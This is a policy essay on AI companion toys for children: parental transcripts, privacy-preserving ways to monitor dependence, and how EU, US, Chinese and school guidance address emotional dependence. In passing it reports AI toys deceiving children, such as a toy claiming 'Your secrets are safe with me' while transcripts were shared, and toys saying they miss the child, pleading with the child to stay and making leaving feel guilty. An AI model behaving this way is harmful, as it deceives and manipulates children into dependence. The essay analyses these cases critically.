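Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) notes that Grem and Bondu give parents written transcripts of conversations, while Miko 3 does not. The case for giving parents this access is strongest for a four-year-old, who may not be able to explain that her toy bear said something strange, and whose parents would normally overhear her playing anyway.

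Transcripts are less useful for spotting dependence. Berkane and colleagues point out that content filters can't catch emotional reliance, and that parents who read the log can easily miss it too. They cite research in which parents rated single events, such as a mention of suicide or flirtation, as high risk, while developmental experts looked for patterns over time. Of the 139 parents' posts in their own study, 37% described supervising a child's use and only 3% described taking part in it. A parent may well learn more from playing with the child and the bear for ten minutes than from reading a month of transcripts.

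Automatic summaries don't solve this yet. Common Sense Media found that "parental insights", features that claim to assess a child's development, were often inaccurate.

Older children also need some privacy. Berkane and colleagues quote one teenager who began to question their sexual orientation during role-play with a chatbot, and another who realised that what they had understood as bullying was sexual assault. Either might have kept quiet if a parent had been reading along.

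Some children are in danger from the parent who has the app. If a seven-year-old tells her AI bear that her stepfather hits her, he could read the transcript on his phone, hit her again, and delete it. Hassan asked Bondu whether it monitors conversations for signs of abuse, and whether it reviews data before a parent deletes them in case they are evidence of a crime. Such a review could preserve evidence, but employees would then read conversations that families had asked the company to erase.

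A narrower arrangement would send only disclosures of serious danger to a trained person outside the family, and the app would not show any that involve a parent or carer. The trained person could distinguish a child saying "Daddy killed me" during a game of dinosaurs from a disclosure that calls for child protection services. False alarms matter even more here than with dependence, because a mistaken report can lead to an investigation of an innocent family. Software should therefore never make the report on its own.

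The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives parents the right to review personal information that a company has collected from a child under 13. A company that stores a child's ordinary secrets may therefore have to show them to the parents, and the surest way to protect those secrets is not to store them. By default, parents of children under about seven could see the last few days of transcripts, while parents of older children could see only when the child used the companion and for how long in total.

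The child should know which of these applies. A companion can tell a ten-year-old that her parents see how long she talks with it but not what they talk about, and that it will try to get help if she is in danger. When The Verge's reporter asked her Eiliko whether it shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

### Four ways to collect less

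In Common Sense Media's poll, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data, 27% were comfortable with saved data that they could view and delete, and 19% accepted storage only on the toy. A maker can meet some of these wishes and still monitor use, but each method misses some information.

| Method | What the maker receives | What it can no longer detect |
|---|---|---|
| On-device summaries | Weekly counts from each toy | Problems that nobody thought to count |
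| Aggregate statistics | Totals for thousands of children | Which child needs help |
| Consenting family panel | Full records from a few hundred families | Rare harms, and harms in families that would never volunteer |
| Short retention | Transcripts from the past week | Changes over months, and the cause of a late complaint |

With on-device summaries, the bear counts late sessions and ignored goodbyes and sends only the numbers. If an update made it tell children that it gets lonely without them, the counts might not show this, and an auditor would have no conversations to check them against. The method also protects privacy less than it seems to when the language model runs on a server, because the child's words still leave the house, although nobody has to keep them.

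Averages can hide considerable harm to a few children. If 20 children out of 10,000 each lose two hours of sleep a night, average sleep falls by about 14 seconds. Counting the children who pass a threshold works better, but the maker still won't know which children are in trouble.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, can hide even each toy's own answer. To report whether a child passed the late-night threshold, the bear's software tosses a virtual coin. On heads it sends the truth, and on tails it tosses again and sends "yes" or "no" at random. A "yes" from Nora's companion therefore proves nothing about Nora. If the true share of children over the threshold is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is

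0.25 + 0.5*p*

so the maker can work back from 26% "yes" answers to a true share of 2%. The cost is precision. With 10,000 toys, that 2% could easily be anything from 0.3% to 3.7%. In the update example, the gap between 4% and 7% would be no larger than the random error, and the maker might leave the worse model in place.

A panel of 300 families who agree to share full records and talk to researchers could show why the number of late sessions had risen. But a harm that affects one child in a thousand has a 74% chance of affecting none of 300 children, and a parent who hurts a child is unlikely to sign up. Children should have a say in joining and be able to leave without giving a reason.

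Keeping transcripts for a week gives staff time to investigate most urgent complaints. It would also have limited what Margolis and Thacker could find to one week of children's conversations. Short retention also helps children who never agreed to have their conversations kept. Hassan asked what protection Bondu gives a child who talks to another family's toy, and a visiting friend can't be expected to read the privacy policy. However, Nora's evenings took a month to go wrong, so the first three weeks of transcripts would have been deleted by the time her mother complained.

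A maker could reasonably combine the methods by collecting usage counts from every toy, keeping a week of transcripts to investigate complaints, and using a panel to understand what isn't clear from the counts. It could still miss a seven-year-old who talks to her bear for ten minutes every afternoon and no longer tells anyone else when she is sad. Her parents might notice, especially if the maker asks them in the monthly check-in who comforts her.

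## What laws require of companions that minors can use

A company that sells an AI companion to children in the European Union has no specific legal duty to find out whether they become dependent on it. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions and that very few countries had proposed their own laws. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would impose duties on how companions are designed and checked, though small companies would be exempt from some of the checking duties.

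### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject it. Much of it concerns social media, video sharing and games. Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use, so the same duties would apply to ChatGPT and Character.AI.

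*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the services that the design rules cover, and toys are not among them. A talking bear would therefore fall under Article 14 only if it counts as an AI companion or a chatbot. It probably would, since putting the software in a toy doesn't change what it does, but Roeingh warns that it is hard to predict where the boundaries of the two definitions lie. The duties apply unless the company has established that the user is over 18, so a company couldn't avoid them by writing "adults only" in its terms.

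The main design rule requires companies to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Unlike UNICEF's recommendation, it doesn't depend on intention, so a company could break the rule without meaning to.

Politicians have described the rule more broadly. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh thinks the text targets design choices that turn companionship into dependence, which leaves companionship itself legal. On that reading, both of Mina's bears could stay on sale, but the first could no longer say that it missed her or hold back a secret when she says goodnight.

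Article 14 also bars companies from carrying information from a minor's earlier conversations into later ones by default, except where safety requires it. The reason given in the proposal's explanatory text is that lasting memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Taken literally, the rule would also cover some harmless uses, such as the second bear remembering where the boat story stopped. If the bear finishes its stories earlier because Mina has been up late all week, it is using an analysis of her past use, and the company would probably have to rely on the safety exception. It also matters who can change the default, because it would protect few twelve-year-olds if they could quickly switch it off themselves.

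A social network, video service or game could not turn on a built-in companion automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and would have to make opting out easy. These rules would affect many younger children, since nearly a quarter of the French 11- and 12-year-olds in YouGov's survey used AI of this kind.

### Who could use a companion, and who would enforce the rules

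The proposal sets no minimum age for AI companions. Children under 13 could use them if a parent allows it through parental controls, but generally couldn't have a social media account. Galissaire asks what evidence justifies the difference. Parental controls are a weak safeguard for the youngest users, since only 32% of parents in the French survey felt well enough supported to help their children with generative AI, and 42% said they had no support at all.

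The European Parliament, which has to approve the KIDS Act, may push for stricter rules. In a non-binding resolution, it proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, with access from 13 if parents consent (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

Any age rule requires companies to know who is a child. Schmon (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the law would put online services behind age gates and reduce everyone's privacy. This is a serious objection to age checks on general chatbots, which millions of adults use for work. It is a weaker objection for toys, because the maker of a toy bear for five-year-olds can treat every user as a child without checking anyone's age.

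Under the KIDS Act, companions and chatbots would be supervised by the authorities that already enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Data protection authorities would still handle personal data. Galissaire notes that one feature could fall under several laws at once, so a regulator that receives a complaint about an AI teddy bear's clingy behavior may first have to work out which authority is responsible.

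### How could a company test for dependence?

Under Article 14, companies would have to assess the risks before putting a companion on the market and keep monitoring it afterwards. Roeingh doubts that they can assess the risks well in advance. A company would have to predict when a design will turn attachment into dependence, even though the harm may take months to appear and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A companion that is always agreeable and available can also feel like a friend, even if it never calls itself one. That manner often comes from the language model's training, which Article 14 does not expressly cover.

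A list of forbidden features would be easier to test. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, includes one in its *Model State Law*. It defines "relationship simulation" to include portraying a chatbot as a friend, romantic partner, therapist or main source of emotional support. It also lists a chatbot's claims to have feelings and its prompts to come back for companionship. A tester could check for most of these in an afternoon, and a company would know in advance what to remove.

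But the list is too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. A toy dragon that says it is happy to see the castle is representing itself as having emotions, so the definition might cover ordinary pretend play. Nora talked to her companion every evening instead of to her mother, but that companion might not match any item on the list.

ITIF would object to both approaches, at least in part. It advises policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", a model's habit of agreeing too readily, and wants more research funding and industry self-regulation instead. Research would help, but it may take years to establish how much agreement is too much for a seven-year-old, and companies will be selling to children that age in the meantime.

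I think the word "likely" is workable if regulators treat the first assessment as a prediction the company must then check. Before release, the company could show that, even after a long conversation, its companion lets children leave, doesn't claim to need them and sometimes mentions other people. It could then follow a sample of families for several months to see whether the prediction was right.

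Micro and small companies would still have to make the first assessment, but the proposal exempts them from monitoring. The EU usually defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 employees and either annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. A company could sell 100,000 AI teddy bears a year at €100 each and still count as small. An AI toy start-up can rent its language model and buy its plush toys from a factory, so the exemption could cover many of the companies whose products nobody has studied.

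This is the proposal's main gap. Lawmakers could narrow it without overloading small companies with paperwork by basing the exemption on the number of children who use a product. A company with 100,000 customers has the money to count late-night sessions, and one with 200 could phone all its customers instead.

### What EU law already forbids

The AI Act already bans systems that exploit people's age-related vulnerabilities, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, 5Rights Foundation welcomes the Commission's guidelines on this ban. In the guidelines, the Commission interprets the ban as protecting everyone under 18, mentions that chatbots can foster emotional dependence, and recognises that harm can build up over time.

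The ban is already in force, but a regulator would have to link a particular design to a distorted decision, and that decision to significant harm. A toy bear that keeps a child up an extra half-hour most nights might never meet that standard, and the ban doesn't require the company to collect the evidence that would show whether it does. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependence "feeble", which seems fair for cases like this one.

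Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. This stops companions from being passed off as people, but it won't do much for the teenager who knew that a character was software and still felt guilty about leaving it.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026 (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). OpenAI had four months to comply, so its extra duties begin around the end of December. It will have to assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to internal data.

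Those researchers could learn how often teenagers talk to ChatGPT late at night, which would be among the most useful data yet on the subject. The audits are less reassuring, because OpenAI chooses its own auditor. Companions below the DSA's size threshold have none of these duties, so a general chatbot that some children use for company will get more outside scrutiny than a small app or toy built only for companionship.

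### A talking bear under toy law

Toy-safety law developed around physical dangers such as small parts and toxic paint. The EU's new toy regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 1 August 2030. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* explains that the regulation covers physical products for children under 14 to play with. It therefore covers a bear with a language model inside, but not an app that runs the same model with the same character.

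According to the regulation's recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties by themselves, a safety assessment should consider the risks of connected toys to mental health. The recitals give no method for doing so. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* finds no AI-specific safety requirement in the regulation's articles. MediaLaws' *Playing by the Rules* identifies one useful provision, Article 25(2)(c), which requires makers of toys covered by the AI Act or certain other technology laws to take children's particular vulnerabilities into account when assessing risks. This duty is binding, and a regulator could argue that those vulnerabilities include a tendency to bond with a toy that talks. But the provision doesn't mention dependence, and a company could satisfy it without visiting any homes where the toy is used.

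Some AI toys will also count as "high-risk" under the AI Act. Their makers would then have to manage risks throughout the product's life and run a system for monitoring it after sale, which comes closer to a duty to keep checking. *Playing by the Rules* explains that a toy's classification depends on whether it needs an assessment by an outside body, though the paper also treats AI toys in general as high-risk. Many toys don't need this assessment if the maker follows the official standards, so a chatting teddy bear may well not count as high-risk.

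The start date is also unclear from that article. It gives 2 August 2027 as the date for products such as toys after the delay lawmakers agreed in 2026, but the original AI Act had already set that date. The correct date is probably 2 August 2028.

Authorities have sometimes had to use laws written for other purposes. In 2017 Germany banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla under its telecommunications law, because the doll's hidden microphone could send conversations elsewhere without people realising. Regulators didn't have to show that the doll was bad for children. The same law wouldn't stop a toy that listens openly and makes a child feel guilty.

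The US Consumer Product Safety Commission checks toys for physical dangers, and *Playing by the Rules* quotes a statement that the commission lacks authority over "non-physical hazards, such as mental, emotional, or psychological harm". The commission can order a recall if a toy bear's battery catches fire, but if the bear begs a child not to leave, parents would have to turn to consumer protection law or the newer state laws on chatbots. A Maryland bill, HB1261, proposed safety assessments and an oversight body for AI toys, and legislators in California and New York have considered multi-year bans on chatbot toys.

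### California's two laws

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law to regulate companion chatbots in detail. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir emotions. The law would seem to cover an AI toy that remembers a child and calls itself her friend, but there is a stronger case for excluding a toy that forgets everything overnight, even if the child loves it just as much.

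Operators must have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours during continuing use, remind the child of this and suggest a break. They must also take measures against sexually explicit images.

The three-hour reminder would miss most of the dependence described so far. The children who had ELLA at home spent less than an hour and a half with it in eight days. A ten-year-old who talks to a companion from nine until eleven every night would never get the reminder, though she would lose two hours of sleep. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits and restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed both provisions before it passed.

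Legal protections for minors also depend on what the company knows about a user's age. Olunrewaju notes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that many services rely mainly on the age users give when they sign up. A child who enters the wrong birth year could lose those protections. Toy makers can't claim that they didn't know their users were children.

From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports are a form of continuing evaluation, but they cover crises rather than dependence, so a child who has replaced her friends with a companion and never mentions suicide won't appear in them. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the state.

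Governor Newsom signed a stronger law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Under California's usual rule, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless its text sets another date. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents and can be liable if it fails to act. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law.

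Time limits appeal to lawmakers because they are easy to check, whereas dependence takes months to study. ITIF opposes them. A limit reduces the hours a child spends with one product, which should protect some sleep. But it applies equally to a happy child who likes long stories and a miserable one who has nobody else, and it doesn't stop a companion from making a child feel guilty within the permitted time. Somebody also has to test whether the limit works, since Miko 3's did not.

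The duty to alert parents addresses a real danger, but companies worried about liability could send an alert whenever they are in doubt. That makes it more important for a trained person to check each alert before it goes out, especially when a parent may be the cause of the child's distress.

### New York and China

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, applies to systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A toy bear that asks a child whether she still feels sad about her hamster could meet this definition, even if its maker doesn't call it a companion.

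New York's 2025 law requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. They must also tell users at the start, and at least every three hours of continued use, that they aren't talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. These duties protect both adults and children, but none requires a company to test for dependence, and the three-hour interval has the same weakness as California's. On 28 October 2026 the governor signed a further law on minors and chatbots, S9051B, so the 2025 law no longer contains all of companies' duties to children in New York.

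China's internet regulator has gone further in asking companies to look at the users themselves. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The rules would bar companies from designing these services to replace social contact or induce dependence. Companies would have to let users leave easily and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. Children would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and guardians could limit their time and block particular characters.

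The draft would also require companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, while protecting their privacy, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Companies would have to send a safety assessment to the provincial authorities when they launched such a service, when they made major changes to it, and when it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Companies selling in China have to follow the adopted wording, which often differs from the draft.

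Of the laws and proposals discussed here, this draft comes closest to imposing the second duty, checking the effect on the child. But a company that scores every user's emotions would hold records like the Eiliko profiles, and Chinese authorities may be able to demand those records. The draft would be safer for children if companies could meet the duty with anonymous counts and a volunteer panel, and assessed individual users only in emergencies.

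### The SAFE KIDS Act and other federal proposals

US federal law still deals mainly with children's data. The FTC has asked companies how they "measure, test, and monitor" the negative effects of companion chatbots on young people, but its inquiry doesn't require them to measure those effects.

The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a US Senate bill from the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff, would require companies to assess the risks to children before launch, before any update with a materially different feature or version, and every year after that. It covers any AI system that holds open-ended conversations and whose replies the company hasn't fully written in advance, which would include most AI toys. A toy that can talk only about one narrow subject would be exempt. The assessment would have to consider data from actual use and differences between age groups. A toy maker that swapped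 its language model after launch would probably have to repeat the assessment.

Under the bill, a chatbot couldn't discourage breaks, suggest that a child needs to return often, or present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. It would have to remind children at least every 30 minutes that it is AI.

The bill is weaker on dependence itself. It bans output "designed to promote" primary reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, but only if the company acted knowingly or recklessly, so intent matters again. The yearly assessment covers a list of harms that includes severe psychological harm, such as a depressive or anxiety disorder. It may not cover a child who is sleeping less and has lost two friends but has no diagnosis. In July 2026, two House Democrats introduced a bill that addresses dependence more directly. It would require companies to regularly assess the risk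 that their products foster emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026).

Under the Senate bill, an outside auditor would also examine each product every year, using test accounts rather than real children's conversations. This protects privacy, but test accounts can't show whether real children become dependent. The rules on auditors' independence may be too strict. The company would pay for the audit, but the auditor can't have received money from any chatbot company in the previous three years. Taken literally, this means an auditor would have to wait three years after each paid audit before doing another. Letting the FTC collect a fee from companies and pay the auditors would avoid this problem.

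The FTC would enforce the Act, and the penalty for failing to maintain a required safeguard would be $1,000 per user. A company with 10,000 young users could owe $10 million.

### Which duties each law contains

The table shows where things stood on 5 December 2026. The entry for China describes the December 2025 draft.

| Law | Status | Design | Testing before release | Continuing evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
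| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | No relationship simulation likely to create dependence; no reuse of earlier chats by default | Risk assessment | Monitoring, except by micro and small companies |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | No harmful exploitation of a child's age; must disclose that it is AI | For high-risk toys, later | For high-risk toys, later |
| EU toy regulation | Applies from August 2030 | Must consider children's vulnerabilities | Safety assessment, with mental health only in a recital | No specific duty to study dependence |
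| DSA (ChatGPT) | Extra duties begin around the end of December 2026 | Must reduce systemic risks | Assessment before major new features | Yearly risk assessment and audit; access for researchers |
| California SB 243 | In force | Reminders every three hours; crisis procedure | No test for dependence | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Signed | Time limits; mental health resources | Safety plan, which may or may not involve tests | Alerts to parents about self-harm |
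| New York's 2025 law | In force | Reminders every three hours; crisis procedure | No test for dependence | No study of dependence |
| China's rules | Draft | No design aimed at dependence; easy exit | Safety assessment at launch | Assessment of users' dependence |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Bill | No output designed to promote reliance or discourage breaks | Assessment before launch and major updates | Yearly assessment and audit |

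## What official bodies, children's organisations and companies advise

The main guidance on children and AI recommends that toy makers build companions that don't pose as a child's friend and that let the child leave when she wants, and that they keep checking the toys after sale. But the two most detailed codes let the company decide how often to check, and neither sets a limit on how many children can become dependent on the toy.

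This guidance matters most in countries with no specific law. SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, says Canada's approach relies entirely on non-binding international standards and voluntary measures.

### What makers should leave out

In 2025, UNICEF added material on AI companions to the third version of its *Guidance on AI and children*. The guidance has ten requirements for governments and companies, which apply wherever a child uses AI, including at home with a toy. One is to support children's development and well-being, but that is too broad to help an engineer decide what a toy may say to a child. The recommendations that Firmino and Vosloo previewed are a little more specific. For example, a chatbot should make clear that it isn't human, and should direct a child who discloses a risk of harm to somewhere she can get help.

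ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which UNICEF and other international bodies signed in November, has a stronger rule on dependence. Any AI that imitates a person must have built-in protection against "unhealthy emotional attachment" by children, whatever the company intended. The word "unhealthy" allows for some attachment, such as a child's love for a toy bear, but the signatories don't explain how to tell a healthy attachment from an unhealthy one.

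5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) is a voluntary code for any AI system that affects people under 18. It lists common risks to children, including "capture", meaning design that holds their attention and exploits their weaker self-control. The entry also covers bonds with chatbots, which may affect how well children connect with friends and family. In a later statement, 5Rights Foundation (2026) adds that general-purpose chatbots create acute risks when companies present them as companions.

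The code is stricter on small companies than the EU's proposed KIDS Act, which would exempt them from monitoring. Under the code, a company's size makes no difference to the level of risk. A start-up that can't meet the code has to narrow its product so that it doesn't affect children, or not build it at all. That seems right for a talking bear, since a small company's bear can harm a child as much as a large company's.

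Australia's eSafety Commissioner wants companies to build safety into AI companions at every stage. This advice is sound but general, and the commissioner's office can also rely on enforceable industry codes.

The most specific guidance is for schools. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated on 19 January 2026, tell suppliers to schools and colleges in England how their products should behave. A product should use phrases like "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" and avoid "I think". It shouldn't tell pupils "You can trust me" or "No one else will understand", or try to build a personal relationship with them. It also mustn't flatter them, make them feel guilty or change how it responds when they try to end the conversation.

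Both of Mina's bears would fail these standards, the first because it told her it had missed her all day and had a secret to tell, and the second because it has a character and talks to her about Leila.

### A school rulebook at bedtime

The department wrote its standards for products that help pupils learn in places where trained staff are on duty, so toy makers would need to adapt several of the standards before using them.

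| School standard | Difficulty at home | Possible adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| No names, characters or "I" statements, except in short role-play with a teaching purpose | A toy bear is a character, and pretend play needs no teaching purpose | Keep the character but drop any claim to need or miss the child |
| No conversations about personal or emotional matters | Children tell toys their troubles without being asked | Let the child raise the subject, answer kindly and bring up a person she could talk to |
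| A hard time limit that only a teacher or administrator can reset | There is no teacher | Let a parent reset it, and finish the story before the limit |
| Alerts to the school's safeguarding lead about signs of dependence | Parents have no safeguarding training, and a parent may be the cause of the distress | Have a trained person outside the family check serious disclosures |
| Logs of what pupils write and what the product replies | The logs would record family life | Count late sessions, and keep transcripts only briefly |

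Other standards can be applied at home unchanged. Suppliers should test each new version or model before release, advice that would have been useful to FoloToy. They should also support product claims with robust evidence. Products should detect spikes in night-time use and pupils who repeatedly refuse to end a session. Both signs are probably more useful at home than at school.

The department wants teachers to know how emotionally engaged each pupil is with a product, without seeing what the pupil wrote. Parents of older children could also be told how engaged their child is without seeing the messages.

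The UK's children's code, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), needs less adapting. It covers online services that children are likely to use, including connected toys, and data protection law backs it, so it is more than advice. Under the code, companies should clearly tell children if somebody is tracking or monitoring them. The ICO also recommends testing with users to find out whether children understand what happens to their data. However, even a company that handles data perfectly could sell a toy bear that pleads with a child to stay.

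### How often to check, and when to stop

The UN joint statement calls for companies to carry out "regular audits and child rights impact assessments", but it doesn't define "regular". Even a single assessment would be progress, since Firmino found no disclosed child rights or data protection assessment for any of the companion apps reviewed.

The Department for Education expects experts in child safety and educational development to monitor how a product affects learners. It says suppliers should publish a child-development impact plan with their design hypotheses, outcome measures and review intervals. A toy maker could adopt this approach almost unchanged. For example, it might hypothesise that ending stories at nine o'clock protects sleep, and measure when children actually fall asleep. The department lets suppliers decide how long the intervals should be. It also lists the plan under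 cognitive development, so a supplier could read it as covering how children learn but not how they make friends.

5Rights Foundation's code says monitoring of high-risk systems must be "constant or frequent" and involve independent assessment. Before launch, the company's leaders must receive a report with a schedule of health checks and the criteria for retiring the product. The code's clearest example of a monitoring interval is a leisure centre that uses AI to decide when the next swimmer can safely go down a waterslide. Lifeguards review the system's performance for the first 15 minutes and then every three hours. The centre has tested the system only in winter, when the slides are quieter, so the code calls for further testing when more people come. A toy maker that tests its bear only in term time has the same problem, because a child may use it far more during the summer holidays.

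It makes sense for a code that covers both waterslides and teddy bears not to set a single review interval, but a company can then choose criteria for further review that its product will never meet. Publishing the launch review, which 5Rights Foundation calls best practice, would at least let outsiders notice this.

The report could commit the company to reviewing the talking bear after three, six and twelve months and after every change of language model. The company could also commit to switching off the bear's conversation if children with the talking version slept at least 15 minutes less a night than children whose bears only play recorded stories, or sooner if there were a serious safety failure. These numbers are debatable, but parents and regulators could hold the company to them.

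The code also requires companies to assess how losing access to a product would affect children before withdrawing it, and to prepare for emergency closures as well as planned ones. If Embodied had done this before it first sold Moxie, it might have had an offline version ready when it ran out of money.

Another approach would treat companions as a public health problem. The policy brief *From bans to recalls* places this approach in a long tradition of holding companies accountable when their products damage health. A recall is easier to justify when the company has already written down what counts as damage.

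| Guidance | Written for | Duty not to build dependence | Duty to keep checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU joint statement | AI that affects children, in any setting | Safeguards against unhealthy attachment | Regular audits, with no interval |
| 5Rights Foundation code | Any AI that affects under-18s | Treats capture as a risk to remove by design | Frequent monitoring of high-risk systems; the company sets review dates and retirement criteria |
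| Department for Education | Schools and colleges in England | Bars relationship-building and tactics that prolong use | Expert monitoring; the supplier sets review dates, with no rule on withdrawal |
| UK children's code | Online services and connected toys | Indirect, through limits on the use of data | Assessment of risks from data use |
| eSafety Commissioner | Companion apps | Safety at every stage of design | No schedule |

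The advice in the five documents is more consistent on how to design AI companions than on how to evaluate them. None of the documents includes a measure of dependence, so two companies could follow the same advice and classify different children as dependent.

### What parents can do

The eSafety Commissioner's advice to parents is about companion apps, but much of it also applies to toys. The Commissioner advises parents to set limits, encourage hobbies and friendships, and help a child notice what prompts her to use the companion, such as boredom or loneliness. If she uses it too much, the advice is to reduce her time gradually. This is kinder than taking the companion away suddenly, particularly if she relies on it for comfort.

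The commissioner also suggests explaining to children that overuse can overstimulate the brain's reward pathways. This is a confident claim, but researchers have barely studied the effect in children who use companions. UNICEF (2026) more cautiously describes the evidence on emotional dependency as "just emerging". Asking a ten-year-old why she was still talking to her companion at eleven at night will probably help her more than explaining reward pathways.

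The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* page lists five warning signs for health professionals to share with families: a child pulls away from friends and relatives, drops hobbies, has mood changes, gets worse grades or prefers AI to people. The first four could equally be signs of bullying or depression, so a doctor who sees them should ask about the companion without assuming it is the cause. The list also suits teenagers better than young children. A five-year-old has no grades, and a parent would learn more from whether she still accepts comfort from people.

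The state advises parents to start talking about AI companions when their children are in elementary school, and to do it without judgement. The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents calls for safeguards in systems that simulate relationships, to protect young people's relationships with real people. Neither document was designed for a talking plush toy, and a paediatrician would have to adapt both for a child who can't yet read.

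The University of Cambridge researchers who watched children under six play with Gabbo encourage parents to play with the toy and the child together at home, talk about what the toy says and keep it in a shared room. This advice is practical only if the toy can hear a child in a noisy living room, which ELLA couldn't always do. A maker that wants parents to follow it should test the toy's microphone with a television on and a sibling making noise nearby.

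Parents may also have trouble finding this advice. Nearly half of the early-years practitioners in the Cambridge survey didn't know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and parents are unlikely to be better informed than people who work with children.

5Rights Foundation warns that many companies leave safety to parents, who can't make up for a badly designed product. For example, a parent can keep an AI teddy bear in the kitchen but can't stop it from sounding hurt when the child leaves.

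### Is six old enough?

The advice on age conflicts, even within one organisation.

| Source | Aged 5 and under | Aged 6 to 12 | Aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media on AI toys | Don't use them | Be cautious before buying | No separate advice |
| Common Sense Media on AI companions | Don't use them | Don't use them | Don't use them |
| Fairplay on AI toys | Don't buy them | Don't buy them | Don't buy them |
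| Cambridge researchers on AI toys | Proceed with caution, in shared rooms | Outside the study | Outside the study |

Common Sense Media, which published Robb and Mann's poll, acknowledges that AI toys share key features with AI companions. Under its advice, a nine-year-old may use a bear that remembers her and calls itself her friend, if her parents are cautious, but shouldn't use an app that does the same. The toy's physical form doesn't justify this difference. It would be more consistent to apply the advice on companions to any toy that claims to be a friend, and to keep "caution" for toys that only tell stories and answer questions.

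The organisation's stricter advice for children aged five and under rests on what developmental researchers know about them, for example that they find it harder to tell a machine from a living thing. It doesn't come directly from the organisation's tests, which used accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13. The testers therefore found the roof-jumping suggestion and similar failures in the age range where the organisation advises caution. Developmental research is a reasonable basis for the stricter advice, but nobody has compared five-year-olds with six-year-olds and found that the risk drops at six.

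In November 2025, Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* told families not to buy AI toys for children of any age that holiday season. Dozens of organisations endorsed it, as did individual experts such as Jenny Radesky, who helped develop the DOSAD framework, and Michelle Ponti, who chairs the Canadian Paediatric Society's digital health task force. Their signatures show that some prominent paediatricians are worried, but don't make the advisory any paediatric society's official position.

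Fairplay argues that AI toys exploit young children's trust, collect intimate data and take over play that a child would otherwise lead. With an ordinary teddy bear, the child has to invent the bear's side of the conversation, and Fairplay's experts think this helps her learn to manage emotions and solve problems. An AI bear supplies that side for her, which is a good reason to expect some loss of this learning. The Cambridge team's observations of clumsy pretend play support that concern.

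Other parts of the advisory go beyond the evidence. Fairplay calls the toys' educational benefits "minimal", but it also criticises companies for claiming benefits without research, and without that research nobody knows how large the benefits are. To show how AI toys might keep children using them, Fairplay cites the Harvard study of goodbyes, which tested companion apps and adults. It also infers that the toys could "drastically" harm social skills, although it admits that the effects of such deep trust are unknown.

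A family can follow Fairplay's advice without waiting for better evidence, because a plain teddy bear costs less and has none of these risks. The advice is less useful to a family whose seven-year-old already sleeps with an AI toy. Those parents may find it more useful to cut back slowly, as the eSafety Commissioner suggests, or to join in, as the Cambridge researchers suggest.

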